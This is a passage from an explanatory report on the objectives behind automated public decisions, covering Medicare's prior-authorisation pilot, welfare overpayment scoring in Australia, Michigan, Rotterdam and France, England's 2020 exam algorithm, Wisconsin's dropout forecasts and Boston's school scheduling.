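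The exemption scheme should reduce some of this work. A doctor or clinic that submits at least ten requests in an assessment period and gets at least 90% approved can skip the reviews for a year or more. The first exemptions were due in July 2026. Clinics that use these services only occasionally may never submit enough requests to qualify.

### Whether the quality adjustment worked

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued CMS for records of the pilot and published about 1,000 pages in September 2026. EFF found widespread failures to meet the 72-hour limit, including one request that had gone unanswered for 83 days. Doctors in Ohio reported patients crying in pain while they waited. Two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved.

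A high refusal rate doesn't prove that the refusals were wrong. Doctors were learning a new system, so many requests may have lacked documents, and CMS had picked services that it believed doctors overused. Financial incentives to refuse requests can't explain everything either. Innovaccer, the company in Ohio, told CMS before the launch that its software wasn't ready and that it would approve every request automatically until it was.

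Letters that CMS sent between January and March add more detail. Hanson (2026), in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, reports that CMS challenged four of the six companies:

- Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some of them for 23 days.
- Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no decision letters at all, as CMS learned in late February.
- Virtix, in Washington, had sent blank or incomplete letters, and CMS wrote of "denial patterns that raise questions" about whether it was following the rules.
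- Innovaccer had missed an extended deadline for opening its online portal. CMS demanded a plan to correct this and threatened to withhold payment.

Genzeon accepted full responsibility and said it had dealt with most causes of the backlog. Zyter blamed technical problems and a late start, and said that by the end of February it was meeting its deadlines. As Hanson points out, the letters don't show that any patient lost treatment they needed.

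The quality adjustment covers timeliness but failed to protect it during those first months. It was poorly suited to the task because CMS can't finish calculating a quarter's payments until at least 120 days after the quarter ends, so the final adjustment for January to March could not arrive before late July. CMS may pay half of the expected amount in advance, but it doesn't adjust for quality until the final calculation. When CMS wanted faster decisions in February, it wrote letters and threatened to withhold money.

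Waits may have continued into the spring. In April the Washington State Hospital Association surveyed 16 hospitals, which reported that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two. The hospitals also said they had hired staff to handle the paperwork. The association represents hospitals that lose income when treatments don't go ahead, and a senator critical of the pilot released the results, so the survey is weaker evidence than CMS's own letters.

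Nobody can yet make the same judgement about accuracy. CMS's concern about Virtix is a warning sign, but estimating an error rate would require clinicians to recheck a representative sample of decisions and publish the results. CMS's audits could provide this evidence.

Lowering the multiplier for the worst companies from 90% to, say, 50% would make errors more expensive, but the companies would still earn money only by refusing requests. CMS could instead fine companies for each wrongful refusal it discovers. If audits and appeals caught one in twenty, the fine would have to be 19 times the payment, or about $73,500 for the stimulator, to remove the profit from wrongful refusals. Or CMS could pay a fee for each review regardless of the decision. The company would have no financial reason to refuse a valid request, but it would also have less reason to search carefully for waste. The ordinary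 contractors are paid for their costs, which has much the same advantage and drawback.

Congress has also had little say in this choice of objective. GAO concluded in May 2026 that the notice launching WISeR was a rule, so CMS should have submitted it to Congress before it took effect. The health department had argued that the notice was only guidance. GAO's finding concerns procedure, not the quality of the reviews. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against considering a repeal.

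### Wasteful care and needed care

CMS has a serious argument for reviewing these services. According to its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, CMS selected them after studying existing coverage rules, medical research and reports from government inspectors. Unnecessary procedures can cause pain, bleeding and infection, so refusing one can help the patient as well as the taxpayer. The pilot doesn't change what Medicare covers, and it excludes emergencies and services for which a delay would be dangerous. Doctors who get approval learn in advance that Medicare will generally pay.

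Skin substitutes, which doctors use on wounds that won't heal, are the strongest example. KFF found that traditional Medicare's spending on them rose from $510 million in 2019 to $10.3 billion in 2024, with several cases of fraud. They accounted for 83% of spending on the services in the pilot. But most of the increase came from higher prices, which prior authorisation doesn't directly affect. In January 2026 CMS also began paying a much lower fixed rate for skin substitutes nationwide, which it expects to cut spending on them by nearly 90%.

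Most of the patients the pilot affects seek treatments other than skin substitutes. Of the 1.1 million people who used the listed services nationwide in 2024, about 908,000 had treatment for orthopaedic pain and only 98,000 had skin substitutes. Spending on the listed services other than skin substitutes had grown by 6.6% in five years, less than Medicare's spending on outpatient and doctors' services as a whole. Slow growth doesn't rule out waste, since a service can be overused at a steady rate. Still, the evidence from skin substitutes is little help in judging whether people with back pain are getting too many injections.

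The first comparison of actual use appeared in November 2026. Brown University's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) summarises a study by researchers there and at the University of Minnesota. They compared records from the six pilot states with those from the rest of the country between January 2024 and June 2026, drawing on Epic Cosmos, a large collection of electronic health records. They used the trend elsewhere to estimate what would have happened in the pilot states without WISeR. For example, if that trend implied 1,000 injections in a month and doctors gave only 850, the estimated effect would be a fall of 15%.

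They found that use of spinal steroid injections, the most common service in the pilot, fell by that much. Combined use of the other services in the study was nearly 20% lower than expected. The gap was widest from January to March and narrowed from April to June. The comparison removes changes that affected all states equally, such as a new treatment that became popular everywhere. It can't remove the effect of something else that happened only in the pilot states at the same time, but the sudden drop when the pilot began makes this explanation less likely.

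The fall includes refusals, requests that doctors never made, and treatments that were delayed. Delay alone could account for much of it. A patient who has an injection every three months gets four a year. If each approval adds two weeks, the interval becomes three and a half months and the yearly number falls to about 3.4, a drop of 14% even with no refusals. Not all patients have regular injections, but this example shows why the fall can't be read as a refusal rate.

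The estimate also can't be read as a reduction in waste. If 150 injections out of 1,000 disappear, the estimate is 15% whether all of them were useless or all of them would have relieved severe pain. Hannah Neprash, the study's lead author, said the key question the researchers could not yet answer was whether the lost care was useful. Michael Barnett, a co-author, suggested that doctors might be adapting quickly, and wondered whether the extra work would be justified if who gets care changed little. The payment formula doesn't distinguish the two cases either, because it counts a wrongful refusal that nobody reverses in full as averted spending.

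CMS has evidence that prior authorisation can save money safely. *Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025) cites an earlier scheme for patients who needed regular, non-emergency ambulance rides. The scheme reduced spending, and CMS found no harm to quality or access when it checked for increases in emergency visits and hospital stays. This supports prior authorisation in general, but Medicare's ordinary contractors, who don't earn a share of what they refuse, handled those requests. The same checks would also miss most of the harm from a wrongly refused injection, because someone whose back hurts too much to walk far may never go to hospital. To detect that harm, CMS would need to ask patients, including those whose doctors never sent a request, about their pain and movement before the decision and again some months later.

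## Benefits administration: counting overpayments but not wrongful accusations or unclaimed aid

Medicare's pilot pays companies for the treatments they refuse. Benefits agencies mostly check claims themselves, but they often judge those checks in a similar way, by how much money they recover from people they overpaid. An overpayment is any amount above what the rules allow, whatever the cause. Fraud also requires intent, and many overpayments begin with a late payslip or a misunderstood form.

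### The costs that agencies set to zero

Suppose an agency is deciding whether to check one recipient's file. Let $p$ be the chance that it has overpaid this person, $R$ the amount it would recover, and $k$ the cost of the staff time. If only recovered money counts, the check is worthwhile when

$$pR > k$$

A fuller version includes what happens to the recipient:

$$pR + qU > k + (1-p)H + wF$$

Here $q$ is the chance that the agency has paid the person too little, and $U$ is the value to them of correcting this. $H$ is the harm of investigating someone who owes nothing, such as days spent finding documents, or rent they can't pay because the agency has suspended their benefit. $w$ is the chance that the agency demands money the person doesn't owe and they can't get the decision reversed, perhaps because the letter never explains the sum. $F$ is the harm when that happens. The usual objective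 sets $U$, $H$ and $F$ to zero.

With invented values of €100 for $k$, €200 for $H$, €5,000 for $F$ and 2% for $w$, the two rules choose different files:

| | File A | File B | File C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of overpayment, and amount | 30%, €1,500 | 15%, €1,000 | 5%, €1,000 |
| Chance of underpayment, and amount | 5%, €1,000 | 5%, €1,000 | 40%, €1,500 |
| Net gain, recovered money only | €350 | €50 | −€50 |
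| Net gain, all costs | €160 | −€170 | €260 |

The narrow rule checks A and B, while the full rule checks A and C, whose owner is probably missing out on money.

Automation matters because it reduces $k$. When a check takes an inspector half a day, people who probably owe nothing are left alone because checking them isn't worth the time. Once sending a demand by computer costs only a few cents, the narrow rule justifies sending one to almost anybody.

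Neither rule covers non-take-up, in which people do not receive a benefit they are entitled to. Someone who has never claimed may have no file to check, so an agency that wants to reach them needs a separate objective.

### Debts by formula in Australia and Michigan

Robodebt, the Australian government's scheme to recover welfare overpayments, used a fixed rule and no machine learning. It took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year, and compared the result with what the person had reported while on benefits. According to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's prudential regulator, APRA, the scheme reached back to the 2010–11 financial year.

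For example, a person might earn A$1,200 a fortnight for half the year, lose the job, and claim benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. Their yearly total of A$15,600 averages A$600 a fortnight, so the rule treats them as having hidden A$600 in each fortnight on benefits. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above A$150 (a simplified rule), the computer calculates a debt of A$2,925, although the person owes nothing.

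An expert who reported to the later inquiry explained in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation) that averaging assumes stable earnings all year. This assumption is poor for people without standard full-time work, especially students, whose academic year doesn't match the tax year. These people are also likely to need benefits. To clear themselves, recipients had to produce payslips that were sometimes several years old.

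The scheme drew heavy criticism in 2016 but continued until November 2019. During that time, tribunals rejected income averaging in many individual cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. An appeal could cancel one person's debt, but the government kept using the formula for everyone else. The scheme wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, or about A$2,000 each, according to The New Daily (2023). A 2019 ruling found the scheme unlawful, and the government reached a A$1.2 billion settlement with victims in 2020.

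The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry with legal powers, reported in July 2023. Its preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes officials going to great lengths "to oblige ministers on a quest for savings", and dishonesty to conceal the scheme's lack of a legal basis. The Commission also found that the projected savings were not real. It heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. Albanese's statement on the findings, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, quotes the Commission's conclusion that "people were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money". In the notation above, the scheme acted on a small $p$ because $k$ was low and it gave $H$ no weight.

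The robodebt Commission made 57 recommendations, including the creation of a body with power to monitor automated decisions, according to The Standard's *Dozens of findings after inquiry into robodebt scheme*. SBS reported that the Commission thought a compensation scheme would be too complex and preferred higher welfare payments. Higher payments would help current recipients but not victims who no longer receive benefits.

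Michigan's unemployment agency used fixed rules to make a more serious accusation, fraud. Its MiDAS system went live in 2013 to detect fraud and recover money. It compared claimants' reports with employers' records, sometimes spreading a quarter's wages evenly over the weeks, as Robodebt did with a year's. If the figures disagreed, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer used. If the claimant didn't reply within ten days, the system could automatically find that they had committed fraud, with a penalty of up to four times the overpayment. The rules therefore treated a missing reply as evidence of intent, although the claimant might simply not have read the questionnaire.

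Claimants' lawsuits and pressure from federal officials led the agency to review its fraud findings. A first review covered 22,427 automatic findings and reversed 93% of them. The completed review reversed 85% of 40,195 automatic findings and 44% of another 22,589 in which staff had played some part. Findings involving staff were wrong far less often, but the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, and a 44% reversal rate is still far too high for accusations of fraud. The state stopped making fully automatic findings in 2015, refunded money, and agreed to a $20 million settlement in 2022.

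### Rotterdam's learned score

Rotterdam hired the consultancy Accenture to build a machine-learning model to identify people who were receiving welfare improperly, and used it from about 2018 to 2021. The model scored each recipient between 0 and 1, and the city selected roughly the top 10% for investigation. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025) explains that the model learned from known fraud cases, so its labels depended on whom the city had investigated before.

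Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 1,000 recipients, 50 of whom break the rules. Inspectors check 400 people at random in one neighbourhood and 100 in the other, and find 20 and 5 offenders. If developers label everyone else as honest in the training data, the first neighbourhood appears four times as risky. Training only on the people inspectors checked would give the correct 5% for both, but only because the inspectors chose at random within each neighbourhood, whereas real investigations often start from a tip-off or a hunch.

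The model used 315 features, including caseworkers' opinions of how well a person coped with setbacks. Van Schie and colleagues took the following figures from a letter by the responsible city alderman:

| Feature | Importance (age = 100) | Removed in 2021? |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 100 | No |
| Days since the city set a language requirement | 15.2 | Yes |
| Days excused from job-seeking on medical grounds | 13.8 | Yes |
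| Mother's age at first childbirth | 11.2 | No |
| Number of children | 10.9 | No |
| Being a woman | 9.9 | Yes |

Rotterdam removed sex from the model but kept a feature that by definition concerns mothers. Van Schie and colleagues conclude from the table that the city's typical suspect was a migrant woman who had become a mother young and had many children. The table alone can't establish this, because importance measures how much a feature affects the scores, not whether it raises or lowers them. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports found better evidence by obtaining the model and testing it on different scenarios. Mothers from outside the Netherlands who were struggling financially were among the highest-risk profiles, and being young and speaking little Dutch raised the risk further. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* adds that the ranking also took account of clothing.

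According to Rotterdam's own audit documents, the model was little more accurate than random sampling. The city could have chosen people to investigate at random, found nearly as much fraud, and spread the burden of investigation across all benefit recipients. It stopped risk scoring after an internal investigation. Amsterdam later designed a supposedly fairer score, Smart Check, but dropped it after a pilot.

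Aggressive checks can also deter eligible people from claiming benefits. Van Schie and colleagues cite Dutch news coverage of people who had become afraid to apply for money they were owed. An agency that counts only overpayments would record this as a success, because people who don't claim can't be overpaid.

### France's overpayment score

The Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (Cnaf) oversees family, housing and low-income benefits for 13.8 million French households. For years it has used a learned score to help choose which files to check. The current version dates from January 2026 and estimates the risk that a household was overpaid by at least €600 over six months, according to Cnaf's *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026). The score therefore predicts overpayment, not fraud. It uses logistic regression, a fairly simple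 method that adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability. Cnaf left nationality, gender, address and the results of earlier checks out of the model, and published the code.

*Mémoire en observations* (2026), a court brief by the digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net and its allies, lists many of the published weights. They are odds ratios, where the odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. One of the score's two models multiplies a household's odds by 2.6 if it receives more than €250 a month of *prime d'activité*, a top-up for low-paid workers. This would raise a risk of 18% to 36%. Earning twice the minimum wage multiplies the odds by 0.4, which would reduce a risk of 18% to 8%.

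Cnaf says some benefits are easier to get wrong. The *prime d'activité* changes with income, so people whose earnings vary have more to report and more chances to make a mistake. People on the minimum income benefit with no earnings are low risk. This reasonably explains why the working poor get higher risk scores, but the government made the benefit complex, and recipients face the resulting checks.

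Ranking files by risk score also gives some groups a larger share of checks than their share of overpayments. Cnaf's *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d'un groupe de travail du comité d'éthique* (2025) reports that 31% of single-parent families' files had a long-lasting overpayment, compared with 18% of all files. Single parents accounted for 27% of long and large overpayments, but 43% of the top 5% of scores under the older model and 49% of the top 1%. This can happen even when the score's probabilities are accurate. If the score used only whether a family had one parent, every family at the top of the list would be a single-parent family, although most overpayments occur in other households.

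The €600 threshold, which helps decide whom inspectors investigate, was a choice. Cnaf had kept it because its descriptive statistics didn't suggest a better figure. When Cnaf's working group discussed the effect of a €1,000 threshold, testing it would have meant building a whole new model, which, according to the minutes, would have taken a disproportionate amount of work.

### The case before the Conseil d'État

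In October 2024, La Quadrature du Net and 14 other organisations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to end the scoring. Ten more joined in January 2026, when La Quadrature du Net wrote in *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) that it expected a public hearing that spring.

One dispute is over who decides which files to check. European data-protection law restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect people, and the EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that calculating a credit score can count as such a decision. Cnaf replies that its inspectors, not the score, decide whether to open a check. Its own figures give some support to both sides. Inspectors see files in order of score and check nearly all of the top 1%, but under the older model they left 37% of files with scores of 0.9 or more unchecked for a year.

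The other dispute is about discrimination. Cnaf argues that it already needs information on income and family to calculate benefits. The claimants answer that using a child's age to set a payment disadvantages nobody, but using it to raise suspicion does. As the claimants quote it, Cnaf accepts that its method, because of how it is built, tends to select more low-income households, but says that selecting at random or by size of payment would put different groups under pressure. The Défenseur des droits, France's official ombudsman, sided with the claimants in an opinion to the court. The ombudsman's *La lutte contre la fraude aux prestations sociales* (2026) describes the use of algorithms across French benefits bodies as uneven but strongly encouraged.

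Random selection would give every household the same chance of a check. According to Cnaf's *Note explicative datamining*, the agency already checks a random sample of 6,000 files each year to map errors across all recipients. Comparing the score's success rate with that sample's would show how many extra overpayments the score finds in return for burdening some households more than others.

### Why agencies look for overpayments

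Agencies do have a duty to protect public money. According to an Assemblée nationale report, France's national auditors refused to certify Cnaf's accounts in 2022 because of weak checks and large overpayments. Cnaf's network also has only 700 inspectors for home visits and interviews. They made 83,196 such checks in 2025, about 119 each. Because they can see very few households, someone has to choose which ones they check.

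Without a score, inspectors would choose more of the cases to check themselves. Cnaf's *Séance du comité d'éthique sur les usages des données* (2025), the minutes of its ethics committee, suggests that inspectors' criteria may be biased. That possible bias is as much a reason to select cases at random as to use a score.

Cnaf gave the committee a more specific reason for ignoring underpayments. Over time, recipients or local offices correct 90% of underpayments but only 40% of overpayments. If both kinds of error were equally common, 60 of every 100 overpayments would remain, compared with 10 of every 100 underpayments, so a check aimed at overpayments would find more errors that would otherwise go uncorrected. This is the best argument for the narrow target, but the 90% figure covers only people who already receive benefits, not those who never claimed. Correcting an underpayment a year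 late also doesn't undo the harm of bills left unpaid during that year.

Checks can find errors in either direction, and Cnaf's *Bilan 2025 de la prévention et de la lutte contre la fraude* (2026) reports both:

| Type of check in 2025 | Number | Owed by recipients | Owed to recipients | Share owed to recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic comparison of records | 27.5 million | €243 million | €200 million | 45% |
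| Documents | 1.6 million | €607 million | €152 million | 20% |
| Home visit or interview | 83,196 | €420 million | €57 million | 12% |

The automatic comparisons found nearly as much money owed to recipients as owed by them. The share owed to recipients is much lower in the checks that take the most staff time. This would happen if inspectors looked where they expected overpayments, but the checks differ in other ways too, so the table doesn't prove that targeting caused the drop. The score prompted only about 160,000 checks in 2024, a small part of the total.

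### Using the same records to find people who are owed money

A benefits agency could instead rank people by $qU$, the money they are probably missing. A mistaken letter that says "you may be entitled to more" wastes an hour and may disappoint someone, but it doesn't accuse them of anything. The agency can therefore write to people with a fairly low chance of being eligible.

Cnaf already does some of this. It uses its records to target campaigns about access to benefits, notably the *prime d'activité*, and members of its ethics committee have asked for more work on unclaimed benefits to balance the search for overpayments. In Britain, some councils search their housing and council-tax records for pensioners who seem entitled to pension credit, a top-up for those on low incomes, and invite them to claim.

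France's largest change aims to prevent errors. Since March 2025, Cnaf has pre-filled income declarations for 6.4 million recipients of the minimum income benefit and the *prime d'activité*, using figures from employers and other agencies. Cnaf describes the income declaration as the most error-prone. A year later, recipients were approving 96% of the pre-filled forms without asking for a correction.

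Cnaf treats the 96% as a sign that the figures are reliable, but people also approve forms they haven't read or don't understand. They may also avoid making corrections because a household that twice reports income at least €150 lower than the form says is 2.9 times as likely to be among the score's targets. Cnaf has grounds for this, since it says most such corrections are wrong. But a recipient whose employer did report too much has to choose between losing benefit and looking suspicious, which is the kind of harm that $F$ represents.

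The number of people who gained money is also unknown. The 6.4 million are people who received a pre-filled form. Nearly all of them would have filled in an ordinary one, and the reform doesn't enrol anyone who has never claimed. Cnaf's checks found €409 million for recipients in 2025, but that total comes from all types of check, not from a search for unclaimed aid.

Measuring the gain from such a search would be fairly easy. Imagine that a council finds 2,000 pensioners who appear to be missing pension credit and writes to a random half of them. Six months later, 180 of those who got a letter are receiving the benefit, as are 60 of those who didn't. About 60 of the 180 would have claimed anyway, so the letters helped about 120 people. If the average award is £60 a week, those people gain about £374,000 a year in total. The council can then write to the other half. Its count would still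 miss pensioners who appear in none of its records, so it would need a household survey to estimate their number.

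## Education: grades, forecasts and practice scores in place of learning and fair treatment

Schools want students to learn, but nobody can observe learning directly, so schools rely on grades, graduation rates and practice scores. These numbers can also determine a young person's future, so how a school or regulator arrives at them matters too.

### England's 2020 exam grades

In March 2020 the government cancelled that summer's exams in England because of the pandemic. These included A levels, which pupils usually take at 18 and universities use to choose students. The government still wanted grades, distributed much as in earlier years, so Ofqual, England's exam regulator, designed a statistical formula to calculate them. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) gives the details.

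For each pupil in each subject, teachers supplied the grade the pupil would most likely have achieved and the pupil's rank within the school. If Ofqual had accepted the teachers' grades, the share of A-level entries with the top grade, A*, would have risen from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%, and the share with a B or better from 51% to 65%.

Teachers could produce this inflation without being dishonest. Suppose each of ten pupils has a 70% chance of a B and a 30% chance of a C. B is the most likely grade for each pupil, so a teacher who follows the instructions predicts ten Bs, while an exam would produce about seven. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed also said they had generally imagined how the pupil would perform on a good day.

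Ofqual had two reasons to keep the national distribution of grades stable. Universities and employers compare people from different years, and they might stop trusting a grade that had suddenly become much more common. Some schools were also more optimistic than others in their predictions, so accepting their grades would have rewarded pupils for having generous teachers. Ofqual trusted teachers' rankings more than their predicted grades because research suggests that teachers are better at comparing pupils than at predicting their grades.

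For each school $j$ and grade $k$, the formula predicted the share of pupils who would get that grade or better:

$$P_{kj} = c_{kj} + r_j\,(q_{kj} - p_{kj})$$

The formula started from the school's past results and corrected them for a stronger or weaker intake. $c_{kj}$ is the share of the school's recent pupils who had reached the grade in that subject. $q_{kj}$ is the share that national patterns would predict for this year's pupils, given their results in previous exams, and $p_{kj}$ is the same prediction for the earlier pupils. For A levels, the previous exams were GCSEs, which pupils take at 16. Ofqual could not find earlier results for everyone, so $r_j$ reduces the adjustment when many are missing.

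In Ofqual's worked example, 6.7% of a school's past pupils had got an A*. The 2020 class had slightly better GCSE results, so the prediction rose to 7.9%. In a class of 35, that meant three A*s, which went to the top three pupils in the teachers' ranking. The pupil ranked 35th failed because a few past pupils had failed. The teachers' predicted grades played no part in a class of this size. Finally, the exam boards could move pupils close to a grade boundary up or down to bring the national totals into line.

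The formula had no term for the quality of a pupil's own work. This mattered most to strong pupils in schools with weak results. In Ofqual's example data, 36.1% of pupils in the top tenth for GCSE results got an A* in the subject, compared with 0.5% of those in the fifth tenth. A school with no A*s in recent years might have one pupil in the top tenth in this year's class of 20, where previous classes had someone in the fifth. The predicted share of A*s would rise from zero to 1.8% of the class, but one pupil is 5% of the class, so the number of A*s would still round to zero. This pupil would have had more than a one-in-three chance of an A* in an exam, but the formula would give them an A at best, unless the national adjustment raised their grade.

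Almost 40% of teachers' grades in England came down by at least one grade, according to Research Live's *Statistics body calls for exam results review*. Ofqual emphasised that 96.4% of calculated grades were within one grade of the teacher's. On about 718,000 A-level entries, the other 3.6% is roughly 26,000 grades that differed by two or more.

Ofqual had tested the formula on 2019 results. After Ofqual excluded schools with fewer than ten entries, more than 90% of predictions fell within one grade of the real result in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. Ofqual considered this broadly comparable to the consistency of human marking in a normal year. But Ofqual assumed in the test that each school's ranking was correct, and nobody could check the 2020 rankings. "Within one grade" is also a loose standard for a pupil whose university place depends on one grade.

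Ofqual made an exception for small classes, where it relied partly or wholly on teachers' grades because the formula is unreliable for a handful of pupils. It applied the full formula in 71% of schools entering pupils for maths, but in under 3% of those entering pupils for Latin. The share of pupils with an A or better exceeded the statistical prediction by 19.7 percentage points in Latin and 0.4 in maths. Most of the correction for teachers' optimism therefore applied to pupils in popular subjects.

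The evidence on social class is more mixed than protesters suggested. In *Differences between CAGs and final grades by socio-economic group* (2020), Ofqual reported that adjustments were similar in size across groups. Better-off pupils lost more at A and A*, while poorer pupils lost more at lower grades. Ofqual found no evidence that its process had introduced bias. But these are averages over large groups, which can look fair even if the formula badly misjudges the strongest pupil in a weak school.

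Ofqual published the A-level results on 13 August 2020 and abandoned the formula within days. Every pupil then received the teacher's grade, or the calculated grade if that was higher. Ofqual conceded in its *Annual Report and Accounts 2020 to 2021* (2021) that the approach "did not command public confidence", and Roger Taylor, its chair at the time, apologised publicly.

The reversal gave the pupil in the weak school a grade based on a teacher's knowledge of their work, but it gave up what the formula had protected. Because nobody received less than the teacher's grade, at least 13.9% of grades had to be A*s, and pupils with strict teachers lost out to pupils with generous ones. No formula could have fully reconciled the two aims without evidence of what each pupil could do, which the cancelled exams would have provided. Ofqual offered exams in the autumn, but that was too late for many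 university places that year.

### Wisconsin's forecasts of who would drop out

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System, which ran from 2012 to 2023, used machine learning to estimate each pupil's chance of finishing high school on time. The model drew on more than 40 facts about each pupil, including attendance, suspensions, changes of school and test scores. The state already recorded whether pupils graduated on time, which provided a ready-made label of the sort that education data scientists described working with in the interviews covered earlier.

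Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, checked the predictions for about 215,000 pupils. Nearly 97% of those the system labelled low-risk graduated on time, as did 83% of the moderate-risk group and just under 70% of the high-risk group. The AUC of 0.80 is good for a forecast made four years ahead, although most pupils labelled high-risk still graduated on time.

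The scores underestimated all pupils' chances of graduating on time, but especially those of white pupils. Among pupils with an actual 80% chance, white pupils scored around 35% and other pupils closer to 60%. The scores were therefore more accurate for non-white pupils, yet a counsellor who started with the lowest scores would have reached white pupils first. Comparing only the size of the errors for each group would have made the system appear to favour non-white pupils.

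To find out whether the labels helped anyone, Perdomo and colleagues compared pupils on either side of the state's 78.5% cut-off, a method called regression discontinuity design. Allowing for a small margin of error, pupils below the cut-off got a high-risk label and those just above it a moderate one. Pupils very close to the cut-off are nearly identical, so any jump in graduation rates there probably comes from the label and whatever the school did in response. The high-risk label raised the graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 11.6.

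Wisconsin has about 65,000 pupils in each year group, and about 11% of them, or 7,150, got a high-risk label. If the effect near the cut-off applied to all of them, the system produced about 340 extra graduates a year. The interval runs from about 140 fewer to 830 more, so the benefit may have been large or nonexistent.

A forecast helps a pupil only if someone acts on it effectively. The state offered schools training and a guide that recommended looking at high-risk pupils first. But according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, it gave them no prescriptive guidance on how to act on the scores and did not systematically record what they did. A counsellor could learn that a 13-year-old was in danger of dropping out and have no tutor, social worker or time to offer. In a typical year, about a third of districts didn't log in to the system.

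Perdomo and colleagues describe a trial in three Midwestern states that randomly assigned about half of 73 schools to adopt an early-warning system. After a year, chronic absence was slightly lower in those schools, but the researchers found no effect on suspensions or on the share of pupils with low grades.

Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether the state needed individual scores. They trained one model on all the data and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as size, spending and local incomes. Among the 11% of pupils each model ranked as most at risk, 61% of the full model's group and 68% of the school-based model's group graduated on time. If help raises a pupil's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, giving it to 1,000 pupils from either group produces 50 more graduates.

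That calculation assumes that help works equally well for both groups, which is hard to test because nobody recorded the help. School-based targeting would also miss pupils who are struggling in successful schools. About 10% of pupils in the test data had less than a 90% chance of graduating under the full model but were not classed as high-risk by the school-based one. But a state can respond to a weak school with smaller classes or better buildings, which it can't give to one pupil at a time. Five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools produced 10% of its dropouts. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that targeting whole schools or districts would be "much more actionable". The result depends on how segregated Wisconsin's schools are, and the researchers caution against applying it to a place like New York City.

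In an October 2023 letter, the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction (2023) told districts it was pausing the system to explore tools that would better meet the needs of staff and pupils. The letter did not mention accuracy or race. The department's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* page still lists the scores as unavailable. Withdrawing the scores removed a possible source of unfairness but didn't give schools any of the help they had lacked.

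### Boston's school start times

Boston's public schools acted on their software's output in 2017, and the problem was the new timetable's effect on families. The district wanted teenagers to start later because research suggests that more sleep helps them learn. One bus can serve an early school and then a late one, so to keep transport costs down, the district had to move younger children earlier. A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) wrote an algorithm to find a schedule.

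The resulting plan would have changed start times at 84% of Boston's 125 schools, according to *5 questions about Boston’s plan to change school start times, answered* (2017). Chakrabarti and Bruzek (2017) reported that most high schools would have started after 8 a.m. and some elementary schools as early as 7:15. Officials expected savings and promised to spend them in classrooms.

Superintendent Tommy Chang also argued that the plan was fairer. Under the existing schedule, 10% of white elementary pupils started before 8 a.m., compared with 31% of Black pupils and 27% of Latino pupils. GBH's *Parents Demand District Ditch Early Classes for Elementary Students* (2017) reports that just under half of each group would have started that early under the new schedule. A measure of the gap between groups would have shown a large improvement, even though a larger share of every group, including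 Black and Latino pupils, would have had early starts.

Parents learned the new school start times in December. WBUR's *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back* (2017) describes a three-year-old whose school would open at 7:15 instead of 8:30. Some schools' start times would have moved by two hours. Schools that started early would also finish early, so parents would have to work shorter days or pay for after-school care. According to WHDH's *Boston schools cancel new start times amid pushback*, one father said that a 2 p.m. finish would make it very hard for his wife to go back to work. The Boston branch of the NAACP, a civil-rights organisation, objected that the changes would burden families of colour the most, according to Metro's *Boston Public Schools will not implement new school start times*.

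On 22 December the district dropped the plan. Chang wrote to families that the shifts had "caused a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended", according to GBH's *Boston Public Schools Reverses Decision to Change Start Times* (2017). Officials had publicly defended the plan in terms of sleep, cost and racial equality, none of which measures how much a family's schedule has to change.

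The district could have capped the change at, say, 30 minutes per school. That would have protected family routines but left less room to move high schools later. It would also have preserved much of the existing schedule, which gave Black children three times as many early starts as white children. Chang said the old times still contained "institutional inequities" and promised to gather wider input from families.

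Boston kept another product of its work with MIT, an algorithm that assigns pupils to stops, links the stops into routes and allocates the buses. The district used it for two years in a row and cut its bus fleet by 7% in 2017, according to *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*. A new route may change a child's stop or pick-up time, but it doesn't change when the school day ends. The same team built this tool and the one Boston dropped, so the likeliest reason the routing tool survived is that it disrupted families much less.

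### Practice scores and AI tutors

A homework chatbot can raise a pupil's marks without teaching them anything. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested this at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023 (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2024). Nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes took part in four 90-minute maths sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

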